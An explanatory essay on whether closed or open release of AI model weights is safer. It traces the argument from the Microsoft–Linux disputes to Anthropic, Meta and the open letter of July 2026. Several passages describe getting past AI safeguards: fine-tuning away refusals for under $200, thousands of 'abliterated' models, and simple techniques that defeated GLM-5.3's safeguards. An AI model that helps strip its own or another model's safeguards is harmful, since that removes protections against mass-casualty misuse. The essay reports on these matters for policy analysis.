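# Closed and open AI development: does proprietary secrecy protect security?

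## The secrets at stake, and the path from Windows and Linux to AI

In closed AI development, a company keeps its model on its own computers and sells access over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. In open development, a company publishes the model as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. Since about 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over which approach is safer for the most capable models. Defenders of closed development say a dangerous model should stay where its maker can monitor its use. Defenders of open release answer that secrecy seldom lasts, and that outsiders find faults a company misses or chooses not to disclose.

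From the late 1990s, Microsoft, which kept the code of its Windows operating system private, competed with Linux, which volunteers and companies wrote together in public. People on each side made claims about security, and supporters of closed and open AI now make many of the same claims. How well those claims apply to AI depends on what a developer keeps secret and from whom.

### Code, programs and weights

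Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language, with names and comments that help other programmers understand what each part is for. A program called a compiler translates this text into instructions that a processor can carry out. Microsoft's ordinary customers receive only the compiled program, which consists of long strings of numbers. Anyone who wants to know how it works must reconstruct the logic piece by piece, a slow process called reverse engineering. Hiding the source code therefore makes a program harder, but not impossible, to study.

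Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, also requires that the licence not exclude any group of people or any purpose, and that the code come in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Linux is the standard example. Outsiders send in improvements, which the project's maintainers accept or refuse, and anyone who dislikes the result may copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking.

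An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a little code and a great many numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer has the model predict each next word in enormous amounts of text, compares the predictions with the actual words, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions more accurate. No one writes the weights by hand or can read them like source code. When a user types a question, the code turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces an answer. Anyone who has the file of weights and computers powerful enough to run it therefore has the model. The file need not be large. The biggest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, which take up about three gigabytes at two bytes each.

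A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and other people can use the model only through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or training code. Companies often call such models "open source", a name that Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) object to in *Open-Access AI*. Their example is Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Its licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and listed forbidden uses, and both terms conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition. Meta could fix both problems by rewriting the licence, but the missing training data is a more fundamental problem. With the weights alone, an engineer can fine-tune a model by training it a little further on chosen examples, but cannot retrain it from the beginning or change its basic design. Nobel and colleagues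 think that even a brilliant outsider could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

Recipients of an open-weight release can modify the model, as they could with source code, but they can see little of how it was made, as with a compiled program. Outsiders cannot repair such a model the way they repair Linux, where a contributor can trace a fault to a line of code and propose a better one.

### What a lost secret costs

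The standard rule about secrecy in security comes from military ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published a survey of these ciphers that listed the requirements for a good one. In modern terms, Petitcolas writes in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else, including the method, should be treated as public knowledge. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly, "the enemy knows the system". An army that loses a cipher machine on a battlefield should only have to change its keys.

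Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to build a system as if the enemy had already read its design, but it does not require anyone to publish that design. A designer who instead relies on the enemy's ignorance practises security through obscurity, a term that engineers mostly use as an insult. Keeping a password secret is not obscurity in this sense, because the owner can change the password. Kerckhoffs's article, *La Cryptographie Militaire*, makes the same point in its third requirement, which provides for replacing the key. Later readers tend to forget this clause, but *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a reprint in translation, highlights it.

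A good way to sort a technology company's secrets is by how easily the owner can replace them after a theft. Passwords and keys are easy to replace. Once the owner issues new ones, the stolen copies no longer work, though the thief still knows whatever they read before the change.

A vulnerability is a different kind of secret. It is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner does not want. While someone knows of the flaw but has not made it public, it is an undisclosed vulnerability, and if attackers can use it before a fix exists, it is a zero-day. The program's maker can end the danger with a patch, but only on machines where people install it. The damage may therefore continue for months, but it has a limit, which the maker can partly control.

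A source code leak cannot be undone, but the only security protection the maker loses is obscurity. Attackers can read the code and look for flaws, and the maker can keep patching the ones they find. In February 2004, parts of the source code of two older versions of Windows, NT 4.0 and 2000, appeared on the internet. eWeek reported that the files did not seem to pose an immediate threat to users, and a developer who had seen them said they were far too incomplete to build a working Windows. A leak may also hurt a company commercially, but copyright still forbids rivals to sell the stolen code.

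Model weights are valuable in themselves, whereas a key is valuable for the access it gives and source code is valuable to an attacker for the flaws it may reveal. A thief who copies the weights needs only computers to use them, and the developer cannot change, monitor or switch off the stolen copy. The same is true of copies of weights that a developer publishes on purpose and later regrets publishing. Only time can reduce the harm, since a newer model may make the old weights less valuable. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how a company uses to build its models, are also impossible to take back, but a thief who has only those must still pay for a training run.

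Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives less guidance about AI than people on either side sometimes suppose. It applies to guarding weights, because a company should assume that intruders know the layout of its data centre and the design of its defences. It doesn't help decide whether to publish the weights, because they are the asset being protected, not the key or the design of the defences.

### Attacks on a product, and harm done with it

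People who ask whether openness is secure may be asking about attacks or about misuse. In an attack, an outsider exploits a product's flaws, as when a criminal uses a mistake in Windows to read the files on a stranger's computer. In misuse, the product's own users harm others with it, as when someone asks a chatbot for help with a fraud or a poison. In the long dispute over operating systems, nearly everyone meant attacks. A capable AI model raises both concerns, and they need different remedies.

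Against an attack through a flaw, the maker and the customer want the same thing. Someone finds the mistake and reports it, the maker writes a patch, and the customer is glad to install it. More readers may mean more reports, which is the usual argument for open code. (More readers may also mean more attackers; which effect wins is a matter for evidence.)

When the threat is misuse, the adversary is the model's own user. The developer of a closed model guards against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running filters, monitoring and account bans. Once people can run a model on their own machines, the provider's filters, monitoring and bans no longer apply, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Nobel and colleagues mention "badLlama", a version of Llama whose makers removed every safeguard, and put the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. The developer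 can publish a safer version, but users who preferred the old one because it was unsafe will not download it.

The same three writers, who are much less enthusiastic about open weights than Meta is, expect public testing to find faults that a company's internal testers miss, though they caution that outsiders without the training data can often only guess at the cause. They also expect that withholding the weights makes it much harder for third parties to remove the safeguards. Both can be true, because finding faults and protecting safeguards are separate problems. Knowing whether Linux has more or fewer exploitable flaws than Windows would therefore not help anyone decide whether to publish a model that can help design a pathogen.

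### Microsoft against Linux

Microsoft's private opinion of Linux became public in the autumn of 1998. Eric Raymond, a programmer and leading advocate of open source, writes in *The Halloween Documents* that an unnamed source sent him a confidential Microsoft memorandum in the last week of October. He added comments over the Halloween weekend and gave the result to the press. Salon (1998) reported a few days later that Microsoft had confirmed the document was authentic. The company also played it down as one engineer's study, not official policy.

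The engineer, Vinod Valloppillil (1998), argued in *Halloween I* that open-source software threatened Microsoft's revenue and the position of its platform, above all on servers. He admired how the movement gathered "the collective IQ of thousands of individuals across the Internet", and he warned his superiors that they were competing with a process and could not beat it as they would beat a company. He thought customers had seen open-source projects match or surpass commercial products, but that the evidence about the code itself was anecdotal. Raymond retorted in a comment by citing researchers' tests of reliability, which do not directly measure security. In those tests, he wrote, between 15 and 43 per cent of the standard utilities failed on commercial versions of Unix, against 9 per cent on Linux.

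Linux had gained its foothold on servers because the internet's protocols, the agreed rules by which computers exchange data, were simple and belonged to nobody. Valloppillil suggested that Microsoft could "deny OSS projects entry into the market" by extending those protocols and inventing new ones ("OSS" meant open-source software). A protocol that only Microsoft fully understood would be commercially useful to the company, whether or not it improved anyone's security.

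In public, Microsoft's executives complained mainly about licences. Linux comes under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute a modified version to make its source code available on the same terms. On 1 June 2001 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed an interview in which Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, called Linux "a cancer that attaches itself in an intellectual property sense to everything it touches". He claimed that a firm that used any open-source software had to open all its other software. This was wrong, as The Register's *Ballmer* pointed out by quoting the licence, which exempts independent works that a company distributes separately. Ballmer was talking about intellectual property, though people still cite the remark as if it had been about safety.

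A month earlier Craig Mundie, a senior vice-president at Microsoft, had mentioned security briefly in *The Commercial Software Model*, a speech at New York University. Mundie (2001) said that open source "has inherent security risks" and moved on to intellectual property in the same sentence. The speech is more revealing about who could already read the source code of Windows. Microsoft's research arm had licensed it to more than 100 academic institutions in 23 countries, and over 1,000 large American customers could get it at no charge. Mundie called this arrangement "Shared Source". Even in 2001, then, Windows was closed in the sense that Microsoft chose who could read its source code.

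Security became central to the debate over open and closed software in May 2002, in a federal court. Microsoft had settled an antitrust case with the Department of Justice the previous November, but nine states and the District of Columbia wanted stricter terms. These would make the company disclose more of its protocols and of its application programming interfaces (APIs), the calls through which one program asks another for a service. Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, testified against the states' demands. Carlson (2002) reported in *Allchin* that he told the judge that sharing such information with competitors could damage national security, since the Defense Department and American forces in Afghanistan depended on computers that ran Windows. The dispute was about disclosing protocols and APIs, though later accounts sometimes say he was defending the secrecy of the source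 code as a whole.

Allchin was asked under cross-examination what Microsoft meant to withhold, and he could name one protocol. The Register printed long extracts of the exchange in *Allchin quizzed on ‘secret’ MS protocols and APIs*. The protocol was part of message queuing, a Windows feature that lets programs leave messages for one another, and it contained a mistake so serious that disclosure would expose any company using it. Allchin said Microsoft was replacing the protocol. A Microsoft spokesman confirmed the flaw to Computerworld and said Microsoft had not yet distributed a fix.

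Kevin Hodges, the lawyer for the states, then read out the evidence of another Microsoft witness, Roger Needham, who ran the company's research laboratory in Cambridge. Needham believed that the security exception in the settlement needed to cover only keys and their locations, which is almost exactly Kerckhoffs's principle. Allchin disagreed, citing the message-queuing flaw.

He had a point, because keeping quiet about a flaw protects customers until the patch is out, and few security engineers would have advised Microsoft to publish that protocol immediately. But this does not justify hiding sound protocols, or hiding any protocol permanently. The settlement also let Microsoft withhold an interface without saying so, which meant outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting customers or keeping out rivals. The 1998 memorandum had given rivals some reason to question Microsoft's motives.

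Allchin's other examples resemble the AI case more closely. He wanted to withhold interfaces that dealt with piracy and with digital rights management, which stops customers from copying music or films. He said Microsoft had to hide the keys for such systems, and the methods for handling them, in code that ran on the customer's own machine. He conceded that people had already reverse-engineered one such scheme and published the details on the internet. This kind of protection has to withstand attempts by the computer's owner, who can spend as long as they like trying to break it. Refusals trained into an open-weight model likewise have to withstand attempts by anyone who has a copy of the model.

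Six weeks after the testimony, Mundie took a milder position. In *Security*, Mundie (2002) told a conference in Toulouse that broad access to source code has a neutral effect on software security, a retreat from the previous year's claim of "inherent security risks". He added that Microsoft did not advocate security through obscurity. It wanted many people to examine its code, but only people it trusted, because an open-source licence cannot keep out "a well-resourced and motivated party" looking for a way to attack.

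On 14 January 2003 Microsoft (2003) announced the Government Security Program, under which national authorities could read Windows source code free of charge, through a review tool, and visit the company's engineers in Redmond. NATO had signed, as had Atlas, a Russian organisation acting with the authority of the Federal Agency for Governmental Communication and Information, Russia's signals intelligence service. Microsoft was in talks with more than 20 countries. *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* (Galli, 2003) described the scheme as an attempt to stem the drift of foreign governments towards Linux. The director of Atlas gave this reading some support, saying that the lack of source code had limited Russian authorities' desire to buy Microsoft products.

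Within eight months of Allchin's appeal to the war in Afghanistan, Microsoft had agreed to show Windows source code to a body that answered to a Russian intelligence agency. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government that joins the programme reads the code under a licence, whereas a protocol disclosed to competitors soon reaches everybody. But a foreign signals agency is surely the kind of well-resourced party Mundie had in mind, and its analysts could remember any flaw they noticed, whatever the licence said. Microsoft either believed that reading the code would help such an agency rather little or thought the sales were worth the risk. The programme still runs. Officials can search but not change the code of Windows, Office, Exchange and other products, and Microsoft lists finding vulnerabilities among the uses.

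The company's hostility to open source faded in the following decade. Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014 and announced that October that Microsoft loves Linux. The Seattle Times' *Microsoft joins Linux Foundation in another nod to open-source code* (2016) dates a change of tone throughout the company from that remark. In November 2016 Microsoft joined the Linux Foundation, which supports the system's development, as a Platinum member (Microsoft, 2016). In 2018 it agreed to buy GitHub, a website where more than 28 million developers kept and shared code, and Nadella declared in the announcement that the company was "all-in on open source". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2020 that the company, and he personally, had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source (The Register, 2020).

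These declarations are weak evidence about security. Nadella was addressing developers whose business he wanted, and Smith was talking about the open-source movement after it had succeeded. Microsoft has still kept the source code of Windows closed to the general public.

### Open and closed AI since 2019

The first well-known dispute over releasing a language model was about how people might misuse it, not about flaws in its code. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce false news and spam. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for abuse, and in November it published the complete weights, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

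OpenAI then became more secretive. It offered GPT-3 only as a service in 2020, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Allchin had defended secrecy for a similar mix of reasons, and outsiders are no better able now to judge how much each reason matters.

Meta took a more open approach. It gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week copies were circulating online. That July it offered Llama 2 for download, with permission for most commercial uses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, later defended the policy by comparing Llama with Linux, which had lagged behind the closed Unix systems of its day before overtaking them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that were its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2, but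 it kept its strongest models closed.

By then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were supplying many of the open-weight models in use. These had typically been less capable than the best American systems, but cheaper. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the top products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the news rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. A government can forbid its own companies to use such a model, but it cannot collect the copies that people elsewhere have downloaded.

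A week after Kimi K3 appeared, a group of technology companies published an open letter urging policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions on them. Microsoft, which led the effort with the chip maker Nvidia, posted the text on its website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. They also wrote that open-source software had "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity", a claim at odds with Allchin's position in 2002. By early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google also signed, though they continued to keep the weights of their best models private.

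## The case for keeping powerful models closed

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the open letter of July 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the fullest recent case for keeping dangerous models closed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, had made a blunter one in 2023. Both were worried about what a model's own users might do with it. Their argument has four steps:

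1. Some capabilities can cause mass harm. Sutskever expected that people would one day find it "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with AI models, in remarks that Business Insider quoted.
2. The provider of a closed model can limit the harm with refusals, monitoring, account bans and updates. Anthropic, for example, runs "a classifier that specifically detects and blocks bioweapon-related outputs", in the words of Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026.
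3. A developer has none of these powers over copies of weights it has released, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", as Amodei wrote that July.
4. The release of dangerous models should therefore wait. If AI is going to be extremely powerful, Sutskever told The Verge, "it just does not make sense to open-source" it, according to the text on downes.ca.

### Why a release cannot be undone

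A developer cannot undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas withholding a model that turns out to be harmless only delays its release. This is a reason to withhold a model until somebody finds out how dangerous it is, even if it is probably harmless. The reason is weaker if delay also does lasting damage, for instance by leaving a few companies with too much power.

Some of the best evidence that safeguards survive release poorly comes from Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also says it is hard to overstate how much open weights help safety research. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from about the end of 2025, he described searching Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for "uncensored" and "abliterated". He found some 7,000 models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. The count does not measure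 how capable the models were or what anyone did with them. Researchers have tried to train refusals that withstand tampering, but their best methods usually fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most.

When Casper and his colleagues removed material on biological hazards from the training data, the finished model resisted tampering about ten times better than models protected by earlier methods. Casper called this a proof of concept. It suggests that the third step of the argument is slightly too strong, since a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out before release. The method probably suits biology better than programming, where finding a flaw to repair takes the same skill as finding one to exploit.

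A provider's records may deter attackers even when its filters fail. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe writes that attackers who used a closed model risked exposing their techniques, goals and targets to defenders, and that this risk helped to limit what they did with AI agents. He thinks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, removed that risk. His account is plausible but hard to check, because it concerns attacks that people decided not to attempt.

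The case for delaying a model's release also depends on what the delay achieves. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders under a scheme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure doesn't show how many have since been patched.

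The head start lasted about five months. By late September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues judged to have strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques defeated its safeguards in most of their simulated tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had held back the weights for safety testing because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. So a company committed to open release accepted that a dangerous model should wait, at least briefly. But one developer's caution delays access to such abilities only until another developer publishes a similar model.

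### Biology, where there is no quick patch

Amodei worries most about biological weapons. Very few people can make one, and those who can have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose. People who want to kill at random seldom have the skill or the discipline. Amodei fears that a capable model would give them the ability by guiding a person of ordinary skill through the work over weeks or months. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had the motive, but he thinks a contagious weapon was beyond its abilities.

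He also answers several objections. Sceptics said in 2023 that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. He replies that search engines never supplied certain key steps or the practical know-how, and that Anthropic's measurements by mid-2025 suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Others would rather control the materials, which he also supports, citing a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The objection he respects most is that disturbed people may lack the patience for a project lasting months, but he calls this flimsy protection because one exception would be enough.

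The evidence for these warnings is thin. No one has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help. In February 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* described them as resting on limited evidence and theoretical problems. Researchers do not agree on why biological attacks have been so rare, which makes it hard to say whether AI is removing the obstacle.

If a biological attack succeeded, defenders would face a disadvantage that programmers do not. The pathogen would spread by itself, while defenders would have to notice it, then develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment to enormous numbers of people. In his July statement Amodei called this "a multi-year operational task in the best case" and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as his example. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation,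 had reached a similar view in August 2025. They identified five broad asymmetries between attack and defence in biology. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of their report, four favour the attacker and one barely favours the defender.

Newer vaccines narrow the gap somewhat. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that manufacturers can redirect mRNA production to a new disease by changing only the genetic sequence, so an attacker can no longer count on months without a countermeasure. The same article concedes that detection and delivery remain harder. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but much of the world waited far longer for doses.

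The usual reply to fears that open weights will be misused is that defenders can download the model too. This reply is stronger for software than for biology. In software, a model that finds a flaw can also help write the patch, and Amodei thinks defenders have a better chance there. In biology, a model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but it would help less with the slow work of making and distributing one. If attackers mainly lack know-how, a public model would therefore help them more than it helps defenders. The argument depends on that condition, and the evidence for it is the weakest part of the case.

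### What Amodei asked for in July 2026

Amodei published his statement on 27 July, three days after the open letter. Amid talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI, some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models. Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

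He described two dangers. The greater, in his view, is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. This danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. The worst case might be a model trained in secret and given only to China's army and its security ministry. The second danger is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will behave in ways their makers did not intend. He thought open weights could add to this second danger, but that banning American firms from using them would not reduce it, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

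He asked for three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which he said could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

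The previous month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had gone further and proposed that the government be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, and that developers be required to protect their weights.

His position is therefore more conditional than Sutskever's was. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", so a model could be released only if it passed, whether open or closed. Open models would still face harder tests if testers followed Casper, who says a realistic test must include attempts to alter the weights. Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, was less careful. He told Bloomberg TV in October that open models are inherently riskier, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz in *Ředitel Anthropic varuje před open source AI modely*.

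Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejected the idea that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had not claimed quite that much. In the text Microsoft posted, they wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that open models "broaden defensive capability". Both statements could be true even if attackers gained more than defenders did.

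### If spies can take the weights

A closed model is out of the public's reach, but a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, centred his argument on this risk in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that American spending and talent would count for nothing if China could "simply steal the model weights" or the methods behind them. He considered most AI companies' security little better than a start-up's. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, had rated itself at level 0 on its own scale. Withstanding North Korea would take about level 3.

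He thought the methods needed protection sooner than the weights. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would not have helped China much, but researchers were already working out how to build its successors, and thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. He estimated that those algorithmic insights could help a Chinese developer as much as a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

Aschenbrenner argued that companies should respond to such warnings by tightening security, though some people conclude that they might as well publish, since spies will get everything anyway. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, vetted staff, research in rooms built for classified work, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He thought companies could not manage this without the government. But he argued that the size of the task "shouldn't lead to fatalism", because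 a company only has to keep ahead of the effort spies are actually making. Trading firms protect secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough.

A spy agency that steals a model has strong reasons to keep it to itself, whereas a published model also reaches criminals, terrorists and every other government. The risk of theft therefore does little to weaken the case for closure as protection against those groups, but it greatly weakens the case for closure as protection against the thief. A company that gives rivalry with China as its reason for secrecy needs defences that can stop China from stealing its models.

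Aschenbrenner cites the precedent of the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics, but fission research did become secret, in Aschenbrenner's words "just in time" to keep it from Nazi Germany. Soviet spies still took the atomic bomb's design from Los Alamos, so the example supports secrecy as a way to gain time.

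His forecasts are hard to judge. He expected American companies to leak key breakthroughs to China within two years. If they did not, he thought a few of them would pull far ahead of open models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the best open-weight model was only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Theft could explain such a small gap, but so could distillation or good research in China.

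### OpenAI's reasons, and the question of revenue

In March 2023 Sutskever openly gave a commercial reason for keeping the details of GPT-4 secret. "It's competitive out there", he said, and many companies wanted to build the same thing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers working on ChatGPT-like tools won't put on safety limits* (2023). He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." A month later, in *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, a talk at Stanford University, Sutskever (2023) granted that open models prevent their builders from concentrating power, but thought it would be irresponsible to open powerful future models. He also said that current models were not that capable, which suggests that OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret more because of competition than danger.

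These remarks no longer describe OpenAI's policy. The company released open weights in 2025 and signed the 2026 letter. The day before the letter appeared, its co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). But OpenAI's practice may have changed less than its tone. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported, without naming a source, that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights.

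Critics say the talk of danger protects sales. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win rules that would handicap open models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. White House adviser David Sacks and others made a similar charge after Anthropic refused to sign the letter, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

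The commercial motive is real, and it explains some decisions that safety concerns cannot. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading American companies do not release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. If an old model has no dangerous capabilities, by Amodei's reasoning its release would be a public good, and a company that withholds it is protecting its business. His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, because a ban would shield Anthropic from cheap competitors, but it counts for less because his proposals on chips and distillation would hold back the same competitors.

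A developer still cannot recall weights after releasing them. The letter's signatories conceded this, even though some of them make money by running open models for customers. Centrum.cz notes that OpenAI gave the same warning in the document accompanying its own open-weight models.

A seller's interest matters more where outsiders have to take its word, as with Anthropic's figures on how much its models would help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders have other evidence on cyberattacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in its own assessment, published twelve days before that of Fasano and colleagues.

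## The case for releasing model weights

Supporters of open weights often treat four separate claims as one argument. The first is that outsiders who can examine a model will find faults that its developer missed. The second is that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. The third is that a country that relies on a few closed providers is vulnerable if one of them fails. The fourth is that determined states will steal closed models anyway, so secrecy mainly excludes allies, universities and small firms. Each claim could be true even if the others are false. Only the fourth implies that secrecy is futile, and it has the largest gap in its reasoning.

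### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft and Nvidia led the open letter that made the claims about scrutiny, defence and dependence. It appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Google, OpenAI and Amazon signed soon after the first 25.

The signatories began with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, they wrote, as well as systems that the American military uses. They wanted AI to develop in the same way, and much of their case was economic. With open weights, a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and a customer need not depend on a single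 supplier. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

American officials had considered such restrictions on Chinese models, according to an Axios report of 20 July summarised by PPC Land. One proposal would have let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked every proposal, but some of them had since left the government.

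The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to track or undo, but still argued that a ban was the wrong response. This loss of control limits the comparison with open-source software, whose developers seldom need to withdraw a release.

The signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique, part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They called "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern that should be addressed with targeted legal and commercial remedies, but did not say which efforts were unlawful. This vagueness may have made it easier for OpenAI, which has models worth copying, to sign alongside companies that would gain from copying them.

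### Scrutiny, defence and dependence

The argument that public scrutiny improves security has a long history in software. In 2000 the open-source panel of a committee that advised the American president on information technology reported that public code might have security advantages, because developers could check it for hidden trap doors and more programmers would look for bugs and write fixes. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who co-chaired the committee and ran IBM's Linux initiative, quoted this advice in *Are Open AI Models Safe?* (2023) and said the argument over AI felt like "revisiting settled questions".

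That goes too far, because the panel was writing about source code, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a trap door. But researchers who have the weights can run as many tests as they like without the developer's permission, measure the activity inside the model as it answers, and train it further to see what abilities emerge. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, whose inner workings only the company's own staff examine.

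A closed developer could let selected outsiders run the same tests, much as Microsoft let selected customers read Windows source code. Scrutiny is therefore a reason to publish weights only if those outsiders would be too few, or too dependent on the company's goodwill, to test the model properly. Both problems are quite likely when the company chooses the outsiders.

The signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities". Here too, a closed provider could offer special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then the provider decides who counts as a defender. Its safeguards can also hinder defenders. Brookings notes that a model trained to refuse hacking requests may refuse to help someone patch a vulnerability, and Hugging Face staff met such refusals in July 2026 while investigating a break-in.

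Mark Zuckerberg made a bolder version of the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay about superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligence skilled at cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, systems would become more secure than they are today because the models would help repair them all. He expected defenders to keep the advantage because they would have more computing power and could get more out of the same model.

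His comparison leaves out closed developers' proposal to give defenders a head start. He also assumes that people will install the repairs. Amodei, in his statement for Anthropic, thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Zuckerberg was less confident about biology. He wrote that there were few precedents to show how likely an attack was, and that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", developers should adjust their strategy. But a developer cannot recall weights it has already published, so it can adjust only later releases. He also wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster, which would help whether or not companies publish weights.

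The claim about dependence is easier to support. The signatories warned that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". The month before, in June 2026, the Trump administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns, according to Fortune. Any business that relied on them had to find a substitute. A business that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever happens to the developer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values this as protection against possible government interference with people's access to information.

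These supporters want the same permanence that worries Amodei. Customers can also protect themselves by keeping accounts with several closed providers, which would help if one company failed but not if a government acted against all of them. People who run an open-weight model still depend on somebody else to train the next one.

### Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024, and Meta since

Zuckerberg had made a different case two years earlier in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. He recalled that the big technology companies each used to build their own closed version of Unix, and that few people expected open-source software to catch up. Linux won developers over because it was cheap and they could modify it. He said it later became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions,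 and he expected AI to develop the same way.

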